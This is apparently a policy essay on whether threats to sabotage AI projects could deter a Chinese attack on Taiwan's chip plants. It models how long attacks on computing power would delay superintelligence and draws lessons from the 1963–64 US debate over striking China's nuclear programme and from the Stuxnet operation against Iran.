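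According to the Taipei Times (2026), the assessment's examples of what Beijing would weigh before using force are the readiness of China's military, Taiwanese politics and whether the United States would intervene. AI is not among them. The omission is weak evidence, because the list is not meant to be complete, but it is consistent with Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's view that politics comes first.

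Taiwan's 2028 election could still bring the two motives together. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reports that American officials think China is waiting for the election and may consider force afterwards if the pro-independence ruling party wins again. On TSMC's schedule, its Arizona packaging plant may not open until 2029. Beijing could therefore have given up hope of a friendlier government in Taipei a year or more before American AI stops depending on the island.

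### Invasion, blockade and destruction

China could stop the flow of chips without invading Taiwan. In a quarantine, its coast guard would stop and inspect ships bound for the island and call it law enforcement. In a blockade, its armed forces would close the island's ports and airspace. China could also destroy the plants with missiles. Domino Theory suggests that a cyber operation could degrade TSMC's production without the political consequences of an open attack.

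These choices would affect the two countries' AI differently. The table shows the likely effects, which are inferences from how the chip industry works.

| Action | American AI | Chinese AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quarantine | Delays or shortages, depending on what China stops and for how long | Little direct harm, though Washington might halt chip sales |
| Blockade | New supply falls sharply as the plants run short of fuel and materials | Loses imported chips that TSMC makes, and probably faces wider sanctions |
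| Invasion | New supply from Taiwan stops, perhaps for years | Loses the same imports and gains plants that it cannot run |
| Destruction | New supply from Taiwan stops until someone rebuilds the plants | Loses the same imports and has no plants left to bargain with |

Chips are light and valuable enough to leave Taiwan by air, so a quarantine of shipping would not stop exports directly. But the island depends heavily on imported energy, and a long interruption of fuel deliveries would force the plants to slow down or close. In March 2026, Lai announced a plan to restart two nuclear power stations, which would make Taiwan somewhat harder to coerce.

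Hsu (2026), in *U.S. Extended Deterrence and China’s Gray-Zone Tactics Against Taiwan*, considers a quarantine or blockade more likely than an invasion in the near future. China's recent exercises have concentrated more on surrounding the island and cutting off its ports than on landings. Taiwan is better prepared for an invasion than for a blockade, and it cannot escort merchant ships through a quarantine. If its navy challenged what China called law enforcement, other countries might blame Taiwan for escalating. Xi has also purged so many senior officers that their replacements will need time before they can run an operation as complex as an invasion.

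Besides sabotage and invasion, China could choose a quarantine or blockade of Taiwan, which could set back American AI without a large-scale war. China could increase the pressure gradually, and could offer to let ships through if the United States accepted limits on its AI projects. It would have no such offer to make if it had destroyed the plants.

Such a bargain would face a commitment problem, because the United States could resume its projects once China lifted the blockade. China would need a way to verify the limits or to restore the blockade. The blockade could also escalate. If the United States tried to break it, the two navies would be operating close together, with both governments under pressure not to back down.

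### Whether sabotage could take the place of an attack on the plants

Sabotage could weaken the AI motive for attacking Taiwan only if China could reliably disrupt projects on American soil. If Chinese leaders were confident of this, and expected to stay confident into the 2030s, they would not need to attack before chip production left the island. They could wait to see whether American AI became dangerous and sabotage it then. This is the best argument that sabotage threats could substitute for preventive war over Taiwan.

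But sabotage and an attack on the plants could also reinforce each other. Suppose an American project has 100 units of compute and receives 50 new ones a year. If sabotage destroyed 40 units, the project could replace them in about ten months. If the loss of Taiwan had cut its supply to 5 a year, replacing them would take eight years. China would therefore gain more from destroying hardware if it also cut off the supply of chips. The chip supply matters much less when sabotage spoils a training run but leaves the computers intact.

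Sabotage would also bring China no closer to unification, whereas a blockade might. Adding a blockade to the earlier model of waiting, sabotage and war shows why this matters. As before, a government loses 100 from domination, 30 from war and 2 from sabotage. Sabotage has a 20% chance of escalating to war and otherwise removes 60% of the threat. With a blockade, the government loses 5, and the blockade has a 40% chance of escalating to war and otherwise removes half of the threat. These numbers are invented, and the table assumes that waiting carries a 35% chance of domination. In the last column, American laboratories have better security, so sabotage removes only 20% of the threat.

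| Choice | Expected loss with weak American security | Expected loss with strong American security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 35 | 35 |
| Sabotage | 19.2 | 30.4 |
| Blockade | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| War | 30 | 30 |

If American AI projects had weak security, a government that cared only about AI would choose to sabotage them. If it also valued the progress a blockade might make towards unification at more than about 8, it would choose the blockade, and the chance of war would rise from 20% to 40%. The ability to sabotage American projects would then do little to protect Taiwan.

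If American laboratories had strong security, the government would choose the blockade even if it cared only about AI. The laboratories would be safer, but Taiwan would be in more danger as the easier target. Hendrycks and Khoja's advice against drastic hardening could help avoid this, though they do not make the argument about Taiwan. Defense Priorities warns that American military build-ups could have a similar effect by persuading Beijing to use force before its prospects got worse.

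Whether better security at American data centres would endanger Taiwan depends on how willing China is to risk war. Chinese leaders who cannot disrupt a data centre may do nothing, because a blockade is far more public and much harder to abandon without embarrassment. Better security would also protect American projects from criminals and other governments, so the danger to Taiwan is not reason enough to leave them exposed.

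Moving chip production out of Taiwan would remove much of the problem. If a blockade dealt with only 20% of the threat because American companies could get most of their chips elsewhere, its expected loss in the example would rise to 33.8, and even weakened sabotage would be at least as good an option. An invasion would also do less to slow American AI, for the same reason. But companies can improve their security faster than TSMC can build and equip plants. If American laboratories became hard to sabotage in 2027 but their chips still went to Taiwan for packaging until 2029, Taiwan would be the most exposed part of the American AI industry for about two years.

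## A 2026 model of how much delay attacks on computing power would buy

Most of the debate over MAIM is about whether governments would dare to attack a rival's AI projects. How long an attack would delay those projects matters just as much for Taiwan, because China has less reason to attack the island's chip plants if it can set back American AI enough by other means.

In a quantitative model published in 2026, even extensive physical attacks on computing power delay superintelligence by only about one to five years, and by no more than three if the attacks come in the last year before a country would have built it. The model's author, whom Delaney mentored, concludes that a country determined enough to keep going would eventually build superintelligence.

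*Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes attacks on data centres in ordinary wars in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine. A government trying to stop a superintelligence project would have a harder task, because it would have to destroy enough computing power to slow the project and then keep the owner from replacing it.

### From destroyed chips to years of delay

The model starts from the amount of "effective compute" a country needs to build either an AI that surpasses human AI researchers or a superintelligence. Effective compute accounts for software as well as hardware, so if a better algorithm gets the same result from half as much computing, each chip counts double.

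The author first estimates when each country would reach the target if nobody attacked it. He or she takes the growth of the world's AI compute from a published forecast, and uses data from Epoch AI to help estimate each country's share and how it is spread among data centres. For software, the author uses a model by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind "AI 2027". In that model, more compute lets researchers run more experiments and more AI assistants, so they find better algorithms sooner. The author then treats an attack as a loss of compute, which slows both hardware and software progress, and calculates how much later the country would reach the target.

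Destroying 50% to 90% of a country's existing compute causes little delay, because the industry adds more compute each year than it did the year before. The maximum delay from attacking only the chip supply is nearly ten times as long. But these attacks become less effective as the country installs the chips it needs, so they work best years before anyone can be sure that superintelligence is near.

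Attacking both existing chips and the supply of new ones does not raise the peak delay much, but the attack stays effective for longer, since a country that has lost its existing chips depends on new ones again. The longest delays come from destroying 90% of the stock and then 90% of the chips the country adds each month. That would amount to an open-ended bombing campaign against a nuclear power, and the author notes that it would make peace much harder to negotiate.

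Stopping the supply of new chips can delay a country much longer than destroying most of the chips it already has. Suppose a country has 1 unit of compute, the amount doubles every year, and a dangerous system needs 4 units. Without an attack, the country reaches 4 units in two years. If an attacker destroys 90% of today's stock but new chips keep arriving on schedule, the country has 2^*t* − 0.9 units after *t* years. It reaches 4 units when 2^*t* = 4.9, which takes log₂(4.9) ≈ 2.29 years, so the attack causes a delay of about three and a half months. If the attacker instead stops all new supply for three years, and growth then resumes where it left off, the delay is three years.

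The result changes if the attack comes just as the country reaches its target but before it can use the chips, or if better software doubles the value of every chip each year. In the software case, the target is the effective compute the country would have had after two years. The table gives the delay in years for each case.

| Attack | Two years early, hardware only | Two years early, with software | At the last moment, hardware only | At the last moment, with software |
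| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Destroy 90% of the stock | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Stop new supply for three years | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

Software improvements shorten every delay above zero, because researchers keep making them while the chips are missing. The example assumes a steady pace of improvement, but in the 2026 model researchers slow down when they have fewer chips, which makes an attack more effective. The example also treats every chip as equally useful, assumes chip production recovers all at once after three years, and gives the government no way to respond.

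### How much depends on the forecasts

Researchers disagree about how fast AI software improves and how much of the improvement depends on having many chips. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes claims that training becomes exponentially more efficient, partly because some of the gains come from tuning, which can only improve efficiency up to a limit. If that is right, software would do less to make up for lost chips, and attacks would cause longer delays than the model suggests.

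*Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* gives another reason to expect longer delays. It summarises experiments in which two innovations accounted for 91% of efficiency gains when the researchers extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2025. They were the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help large models much more than small ones. The strike model assumes that improvements work equally well at every scale, so it may understate what a country loses when it can no longer train very large models.

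However, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations and calculates how many researchers could still have discovered under various limits on computing power. It concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This is compatible with the experiments, because researchers may need few chips to discover an idea but many to benefit from it. If so, a country that lost most of its data centres would fall behind while it rebuilt, but would catch up quickly once new chips arrived.

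The hardware forecast is also uncertain. Hsiao (2026), in *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure*, reports that land, electricity and local support may now limit the industry as much as chips do, citing a large data centre project in Virginia that its developer cancelled. If sites and power are scarce, a destroyed data centre would take longer to replace, and a chip shortage would matter less because sites and power would already be limiting growth. Attacks on data centres and on the chip supply would then be closer in value than in the model, making Taiwan a somewhat less attractive target.

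The model also assumes that the country under attack pays whatever it takes to keep building on schedule. The author admits that private investors and insurers would probably be reluctant to back data centres that a foreign power had started bombing. The government might replace their money, but doing so slowly would lengthen the delay.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a cruder rule that equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of about one to two years. By this rule, permanently losing 90% of one's compute, a tenfold cut, would cause a delay of about one to two years. That is a rough upper limit for attacks on existing data centres, because their owners would start replacing the chips immediately.

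### What a government could do with its remaining chips

A government under attack could take control of the surviving chips and give them to its leading AI project. The author assumes it could pool nine-tenths of those chips and of later supply, and use them only for AI research. In the model, this nearly cancels the effect of a single attack on both the data centres and the chip supply.

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its leading company has 20. The author assumes that serving customers takes up 37% of the company's compute, which would leave 12.6 units for research. If an attack destroyed 90% of the country's compute and the government pooled nine-tenths of the rest in one project, the project would have 9 units, less than a third below what the company had for research. If the attack stopped only the supply of new chips, the same pooling would give the project 90 units,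 about seven times what the company had. That increase equals almost three years of growth at one doubling a year, so an attack meant to cause a three-year delay could bring a dangerous system closer.

The author calls weak attacks of this kind "involuntary industrial policy". For example, China might blockade Taiwan to deprive American laboratories of chips, but instead frighten Washington into giving its best laboratory more computing power than it would otherwise have had. A blockade might therefore reduce the threat much less than Chinese leaders expected.

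Pooling chips reduces the delay from an attack only if the government would not have pooled them anyway. The paper points out that the fears that might lead one country to attack would also lead the other to nationalise its AI industry. If the United States had already pooled its chips, it would have no reserve to draw on, and an attack would cause nearly the full delay.

China may use up this reserve first. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, the Washington think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies) expects Beijing to concentrate its chips in very large clusters so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match the American ones. That would leave China with little to pool after an American attack. American companies still compete with one another for chips, so Washington has much more to gain from pooling.

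### Why the most effective attack leads to Taiwan

The author estimates that destroying the few plants that make and package the most advanced chips would probably remove more than 90% of future compute for years. Most of that capacity is in Taiwan. A Chinese government looking for the physical attack that would delay American AI the most, at least several years in advance, would therefore consider attacking the island, which sabotage was supposed to make unnecessary.

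The escalation ladder keeps a conflict limited only if its milder steps are effective enough for a government to stop there. In the model, destroying American data centres achieves little unless the attacker also cuts off the chip supply. Attacking American soil is also probably more dangerous for China than attacking Taiwan. Chinese leaders who had decided to use force might therefore see little reason to attack the data centres first.

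The author thinks that China would find it easiest to contemplate a strike on a handful of sites, because it could present the strike as limited and offer to negotiate. But such a strike would be too weak to relieve the fear behind it, since a delay of several years would require attacks on dozens of sites. An attack on that scale would be hard to tell apart from the start of a general war. On these estimates, physical attacks on computing power are unlikely to provide the limited and effective option that the substitution claim requires.

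Timing may partly protect Taiwan. Suppose Chinese leaders rate the harm from American domination at 100 and the harm from a war over the island at 30. At an early stage they see a 20% chance of domination, and attacking the chip plants would remove 60% of that risk, reducing the expected harm by 12. Later they see a 90% chance, but American companies have installed most of the chips they need, so the same attack would remove only 5% of the risk and reduce the expected harm by 4.5. Both reductions are smaller than the harm from a war. If leaders put the chance of domination at 60% at the early stage, however, the attack would reduce the expected harm by 36, which is more than the war would cause. The main danger to Taiwan therefore comes from leaders who become convinced that domination is likely long before there is clear evidence.

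Estimates of how long the loss of Taiwan's chips would last vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report that other companies would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another discussion predicting 15 years of chip production at the level of the early 2000s. In the worked example, stopping supply for 20 months delays the country by 20 months if software is left out, so the choice between these estimates matters more than almost any other input.

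The post also leaves open which country would gain, since China would lose its foreign chips too. American companies would still have the plant in Arizona and whatever Intel could make. If each country then disabled the other's remaining plants, the larger American stock of existing chips might decide the race. An attack on Taiwan could therefore slow both countries, giving China a few more years but leaving the American lead roughly unchanged.

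The post mentions a forecasting scenario in which China blockades Taiwan as late as 2034, in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI. MAIM's critics worry about this sequence, in which sabotage causes a crisis over Taiwan.

### China's weaker position

The author considers a Chinese attack on American compute almost infeasible. China would have to destroy many more sites than the United States would, with armed forces much less able to operate far from home. Attacking the American chip supply would also cut off many of the chips China imports or smuggles. If the United States then struck back in proportion, China would end up further behind than it started.

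An American attack would also be very difficult, though Wilkins reports that a former official has called for the United States to prepare for one. But China has far less compute to destroy. The model uses an estimate that China has about 14% of the world's AI compute and lowers this to 9% by the time of the attack, assuming that stricter controls will reduce imports, smuggling and the use of chips abroad. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* likewise puts the American advantage at about ten to one. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* also describes a substantial lead for democracies and says export controls help defend it.

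The 9% figure may be too low if Beijing accepts the H200 chips that Washington now lets Nvidia sell. A larger Chinese share would give the United States more to attack, but it would not make American data centres easier for China to attack.

Sabotage threats could substitute for preventive war over Taiwan only if China has a limited option of its own. If physical attacks are out of reach, China has to rely on cyber sabotage or theft, and the model covers neither. The author expects some early cyberattacks to succeed. But after a few serious incidents, American companies might isolate their most important computers and screen their staff properly, which would leave China with fewer options short of violence.

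The author does not reject deterrence altogether, suggesting that cyberattacks or economic sanctions might dissuade a government. Nobody has modelled their effects in the same way. If cyber sabotage alone could reliably delay a project by two or three years, China would have what the substitution claim requires, and the weakness of its physical options would hardly matter. If it could delay a project only by weeks, Taiwan would be the one large weak point in American AI that China could easily reach.

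China could also skip sabotage and threaten war. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) contains a fictional scenario in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and develops an AI that can do almost all remote work. China cannot steal the system and fears that it will lead to an intelligence explosion, so it threatens a "hot war" unless American development slows. To avoid a possible nuclear war, the two governments reach an agreement under which China mainly monitors the United States and perhaps receives a share of the economic benefits.

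Nobody attacks anything in this scenario, so the threat of war serves as the deterrent, where MAIM would use the threat of sabotage. The outcome is good for Taiwan if Washington believes the threat. Otherwise, China must either back down or start the war it threatened, most obviously near its own territory.

### What China could do with a few extra years

A delay postpones the shift in power without making it smaller. If American AI would have given the United States a decisive advantage in 2032 and an attack postpones this to 2035, China faces the same commitment problem three years later, when the United States may have better defences. China gains from the attack only if it uses the time to catch up, protect itself or reach an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a temporary measure, so three years might be enough for their purposes.

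The author doubts that time gained by force would be much use. An attack would show the United States that China was an immediate threat, and so reduce any chance that the winner of the race would treat the loser generously. The victim would probably move its AI projects into protected sites under military control and concentrate on the capabilities most useful against its attacker. The two governments might still agree to inspections, but each would have strong reasons to cheat.

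The United States and China could get a similar delay by agreement. In Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. The five-year pause would be as long as the longest delays in the strike model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that both countries could continue safety research during such a pause, and that neither would fall behind a rival that was still advancing.

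*Agreements Have a Clock* models how much monitoring an agreement of this kind needs. In one example, voluntary cooperation can last about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling the cost prevents the two sides from cooperating at all.

In the same model, a country six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much compute as the leader. The leader would then have less time to notice and respond to cheating, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A successful attack on American compute could bring the United States down to China's level, which would make a later agreement harder to enforce. The attack might also make Washington more willing to sign one, because American leaders would be less likely to expect a decisive lead after losing most of their data centres.

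## The American debate of 1963–64 on stopping China's bomb

In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it could test a bomb. The State Department expected a successful attack to delay the programme by four to five years at best, about as long as the largest attacks in the 2026 model would delay superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the episode as a precedent for preventive action, but President Lyndon Johnson decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

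The fullest account is Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), which draws on declassified documents at the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. Mao Zedong authorised China's nuclear programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. A second crisis there in 1958, and the American nuclear weapons then on Taiwan, convinced him that he had been right.

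### Kennedy's fear and the options on paper

President Kennedy was more alarmed than most of his analysts. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be intolerable and wanted to be ready to act if China did not stop its nuclear program. The government had not yet made a comprehensive study of what a Chinese bomb would change. William Foster, who ran the arms control agency, later recalled Kennedy wondering whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) quotes Foster himself telling a White House meeting that the Soviet Union and the United States could handle China together, even if this took "an accidental drop on their facilities".

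In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, listed ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. These ranged from diplomacy and propaganda through sabotage, blockade and conventional bombing to a nuclear strike on a single target. The Chiefs thought open force unrealistic, partly because nothing guaranteed that China would keep a treaty it had signed under duress, a commitment problem for which they had no solution.

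That December, at the Pentagon's request, they still prepared a plan for a conventional air attack. The plan required so many flights that they proposed looking at nuclear weapons instead. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, then compared the main options in a secret study, *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (1964). The table gives the main difficulty with each option.

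| Option | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- |
| American air attack with conventional bombs | Destroying the plants for good would take a heavy attack deep inside China, which Beijing or Moscow might take for the start of a general war |
| Air attack by Taiwan | Taiwan had no significant bomber force, and the United States could not hide its help |
| Sabotage by agents already in China | The United States had no such agents |
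| Sabotage by a team dropped from the air by Taiwan | The team could damage a plant but probably not destroy it, and several plants would need raids at about the same time |

Johnson considered covert action the most politically feasible option. He thought a hundred men might overwhelm the guards at one plant long enough to wreck key equipment, though they would almost certainly die there. China might then hide the damage or make superficial repairs, leaving the United States unable to tell from photographs whether the plant still worked. A state that sabotaged AI projects could face the same uncertainty, and might attack again because it did not know that its first attack had succeeded.

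### Taiwan as the saboteur

The idea of using commandos from Taiwan gained ground in September 1963, when General Chiang Ching-kuo visited Washington. He ran Taiwan's security services and was the son of its president, Chiang Kai-shek, who still hoped to retake the mainland. According to the State Department's *Draft Minutes* (1963) of his meeting with Bundy, he welcomed Kennedy's public acknowledgement of the Chinese threat but said that the new test ban treaty would not solve every problem. He asked for American transport and technical help for a raid on China's nuclear plants. Bundy was interested in anything that might delay the programme, but he wanted careful study first and warned against starting a major conflict.

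Kennedy met Chiang the next day and asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou, a suspected reactor site in northern China, without being shot down. Chiang replied that CIA officials had called the operation feasible. Kennedy did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 landing in Cuba that he had approved, and said that plans had to rest on better intelligence. The CIA and Chiang then agreed to form a joint planning group, and any raid would need both governments' approval.

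Washington and Taipei wanted different things. Washington wanted to delay the bomb without a war, but a raid that drew the United States into a war with China might have helped Chiang's father return to the mainland. A government that relies on a partner for sabotage also depends on that partner's willingness to stop.

Using Taiwan for the raid would not have shielded the United States much from blame either. Johnson expected everyone to assume that Washington had approved it, and he thought China might retaliate against the island. The United States would then have had to choose between counterattacking, which would widen the conflict and could start the war with China that the sabotage was meant to avoid, and merely protesting, which would damage its relations with Taiwan.

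### The approach to Moscow

American officials hoped that the Soviet Union, which had fallen out with China, would help or at least stand aside. The Joint Chiefs thought the Soviet response could decide whether China gave in quickly or the conflict escalated. One Pentagon paper even proposed joint American and Soviet air strikes.

When Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963, Dobrynin complained instead about an American plan to give West Germany and other allies a share in a NATO nuclear force. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up the plan in return for Soviet help, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved in it. In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev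 was not interested. He expected China to become more restrained once it had the bomb, because in his experience those without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest.

Bundy tried again in September 1964, three weeks before the test, but Dobrynin took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance for either superpower. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1964) records him telling Rusk four days after the test that China would need some time to become a nuclear power.

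Khrushchev had good reason to refuse even if he was worried. Burr and Richelson point out that plotting with the United States against another communist state would have badly damaged his standing in the communist world if word had leaked.

### Why the State Department advised against an attack

Robert Johnson argued in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China and China would be unable to do the same for many years. He expected Chinese leaders to use the bomb mainly to deter attacks on their own territory, and thought its political effect on China's neighbours was the larger danger. Robert Komer, who worked for Bundy, concluded that if China was going to stay cautious, the United States had less reason to attack.

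The 1964 study added several reasons why an attack might fail or backfire, including poor intelligence. Analysts knew of two production sites, a reactor at Baotou and an unfinished uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, and suspected that two other areas might contain plutonium facilities. If each suspected area had a 30% chance of containing a reactor, destroying both known sites would have had only about a 49% chance of stopping production (0.7 × 0.7). If the raid on each known site also had only a 60% chance of success, the chance of stopping production would have fallen to about 18% (0.49 × 0.6 × 0.6).

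Analysts had misjudged even the sites they knew about. Burr and Richelson write that Baotou had no plutonium reactor, and that Lanzhou had produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. A successful raid on Baotou alone would have missed Lanzhou, which made the fuel for China's first bomb. The CIA was also wrong about the timing, estimating in late August that China would not test until after the end of the year, at least ten weeks later than it did.

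Another objection was that China could rebuild after a successful attack. Johnson expected it to do so within four or five years, and the United States would then have to decide whether to attack again in worse conditions. Preventing China from rebuilding would have meant killing its scientists and destroying its laboratories, which aerial photographs could not reliably identify. He also warned that an unprovoked attack would make the United States look like the main threat to peace in Asia, and that Chinese propaganda would portray the United States as a white country keeping others weak.

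Part of the study bears directly on MAIM, because Johnson also considered threatening an attack in advance. He thought a general warning would help China justify its bomb, prompt it to put air defences around the plants, and oblige the United States to carry out the threat even when it would rather not. He preferred a threat tied to a particular act of Chinese aggression. He also mentioned the subtler possibility of letting China discover that pilots from Taiwan were training to bomb its nuclear plants. This would have come close to deterrence by the threat of sabotage, but it would again have made Taiwan the obvious target for retaliation.

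### The decision of September 1964

At a meeting on 15 September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers preferred letting China test a bomb to having the United States launch an unprovoked attack alone. They would consider striking China's nuclear plants if the two countries were already fighting, and they wanted to ask the Soviet Union again about joint action. Johnson agreed the same day. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson 2001) reproduces Bundy's record of the meeting.

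It is hard to say which reason mattered most. Johnson was also trying to keep China out of the war in Vietnam, and he was weeks from an election in which he was running as the peace candidate. He may never have read the full study, though Rusk had sent him a summary of its argument. Not all of his advisers were convinced that a Chinese bomb would matter so little. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that Bundy wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, but Burr and Richelson think he may only have meant further study.

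The argument continued after the decision. A Pentagon paper written nine days before the test warned that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might put 100 million American lives at risk. Burr's *The United States, China, and the Bomb* describes a dissent by George Rathjens of the arms control agency, who thought Robert Johnson had given too little weight to the value of discouraging other countries from building bombs. A presidential committee considered an attack but did not recommend one. Chiang Kai-shek demanded American help to destroy China's nuclear plants before it could deliver its weapons, but Washington offered him reassurance instead.

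The less alarmed analysts turned out to be right about China, which built a fairly small nuclear force and did not launch a wave of attacks on its neighbours. Burr and Richelson conclude that attacking China's nuclear programme would have done far more harm than good.

### Whether sabotage would have replaced a war

The United States drew up a limited option but did not use it, and war did not follow. This counts against any claim that a government that forgoes sabotage must eventually fight. But sabotage would not have been a substitute for war here, because no senior American official in Burr and Richelson's account argued for a large war to stop the bomb. Sabotage could have started such a war, so the episode better fits the objection that sabotage adds a trigger for war.

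In the earlier model of waiting, sabotage and war, a government prefers to wait if it thinks the chance of domination is below about 12%. Robert Johnson in effect put the chance close to zero. Kennedy was much more worried, and nobody knows what he would have decided if he had lived. The raid was equally feasible for Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, so any difference between them lay in how much each feared a Chinese bomb.

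The debate still supports a weaker version of the substitution claim. President Johnson could wait partly because he kept the option of attacking later if China became aggressive. But his advisers expected to use that option during a war, and Robert Johnson also preferred to save sabotage for a response to Chinese aggression, such as an attack on Taiwan. MAIM instead relies on the threat of sabotage to prevent a war.

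Several differences limit what we can infer about AI from this case. The United States held back even though China did not yet have nuclear weapons. Today, an attack on either country's AI projects would risk nuclear retaliation, which should make restraint more likely. There were also few targets in China, whereas in the 2026 model, a delay of several years requires attacks on dozens of data centres.

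In 1964, Taiwan would have supplied the saboteurs, and China would have attacked it in retaliation. Taiwan had no chip industry then, so seizing or blockading it would not have slowed American weapons research. Today an attack on the island would set back American AI, which gives China a reason to strike there first.

The most important difference is how much the worried government stood to lose. The United States remained far stronger than China after the first Chinese bomb, so it could tolerate some error in judging Mao's intentions. In a race for superintelligence, Chinese leaders would face a rival that was already ahead and might soon be able to dominate them. If they believed that, they would find it much harder to accept the result.

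## Sabotage and war over Iran's nuclear programme

The United States left China's nuclear programme alone in 1964, but it began to sabotage Iran's under President Clinton. Later administrations continued the sabotage, partly to keep Israel from bombing the programme. Israel and the United States bombed it anyway in June 2025, and a much larger war began on 28 February 2026. No other strategic programme has faced sabotage for so long while governments considered a preventive attack, and Hendrycks and Khoja use Iran's case as an analogy for MAIM.

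### The Stuxnet operation

The best-known operation, code-named Olympic Games, began in 2006, according to *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), which draws on interviews with American, European and Israeli officials. Iran had just resumed work at Natanz, an underground plant that enriches uranium in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. Lightly enriched uranium fuels power stations, but further enrichment can make it usable in a bomb. Iran denied wanting a bomb, and American intelligence later concluded that Iran had suspended most of its weapons work after 2003.

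Vice President Dick Cheney and other hawks urged President Bush to consider air strikes. The administration reviewed the option several times and decided that it would inflame a region already at war, with uncertain results. Bush also doubted that a cyberattack would achieve much but, with few alternatives, he authorised one. One participant told Sanger that the aim was to "throw a little sand in the gears".

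The United States brought Israel into the operation for its technical skill and its intelligence on Natanz, and also to dissuade it from attacking. Officials thought Israel would hold back only if it believed the sabotage was working, and would believe this only if it took part in every stage. Washington was therefore deliberately using sabotage as a substitute for a preventive strike, although the strike it feared was Israel's rather than its own.

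The first attacks, in 2008, were small, and Iranian engineers did not know why their centrifuges were failing. When a few broke, the engineers shut down whole groups of 164 to look for the cause, and managers fired people. President Obama expanded the operation. In the summer of 2010, the computer worm used in the attacks escaped from Natanz and spread around the world, and security researchers named it Stuxnet. Obama asked his advisers whether to stop, then decided to continue. He had told aides that if the operation failed, sanctions and diplomacy would have no time to work, and Israel might start a war that could spread through the region.

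### How much the sabotage delayed Iran

Sanger reports that the last attack in the series, a few weeks after the worm's discovery, disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then spinning. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, relied on quarterly reports by International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors and dated a loss of the same size several months earlier, to late 2009 or early 2010. They work at the Institute for Science and International Security, which monitors nuclear programmes. They considered Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation for the loss.

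The thousand centrifuges that Stuxnet may have broken were about a fifth of those running but little more than a tenth of the 8,692 that Iran had installed at the peak. Up to 10% of these machines broke each year anyway, so Stuxnet may have caused about a year's worth of ordinary breakage in a few months.

Iran's production of enriched uranium still rose. Albright and colleagues found a significant increase between November 2009 and February 2010, which Iran then sustained. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2011) calculated that output in the second half of 2010 was about 65% higher than in 2009. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, output rose from 80 to 120 kilograms a month during the attacks, and Iran's stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

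Output might have risen faster without the sabotage, so these figures do not prove that it failed. Albright and colleagues point out that the plant produced much less than its design allowed, and that after February 2010 it used more raw material to make the same amount. Six groups of 164 centrifuges were still out of action in August.

Estimates of the delay differ so much because the longer ones depend on a guess about how fast Iran would otherwise have expanded the plant. A plant that loses a fifth of its running machines for six months loses about five weeks' worth of production. Anyone who claims a longer delay has to assume that the attacks also slowed the plant's expansion, for example because engineers stopped trusting their equipment.

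Officials tended to guess generously about the worm's effect, and outside analysts were more sceptical. In The New York Times' *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes. Left Unspoken on Iran?* (2016), Sanger gave a lower figure than the administration's. The political scientist Jon Lindsay thought the effect was only temporary. Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the 2009 version of the worm was neither very effective nor well timed. The Institute for Science and International Security took a middle position in a draft report quoted in Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011).

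| Who made the estimate | Estimated effect on Iran's programme |
| --- | --- |
| Early commentators, according to the Cato Institute | Delay of three to five years |
| Obama administration, according to Sanger | Delay of 18 months to two years |
| The New York Times, 2016 | Delay of a year or so |
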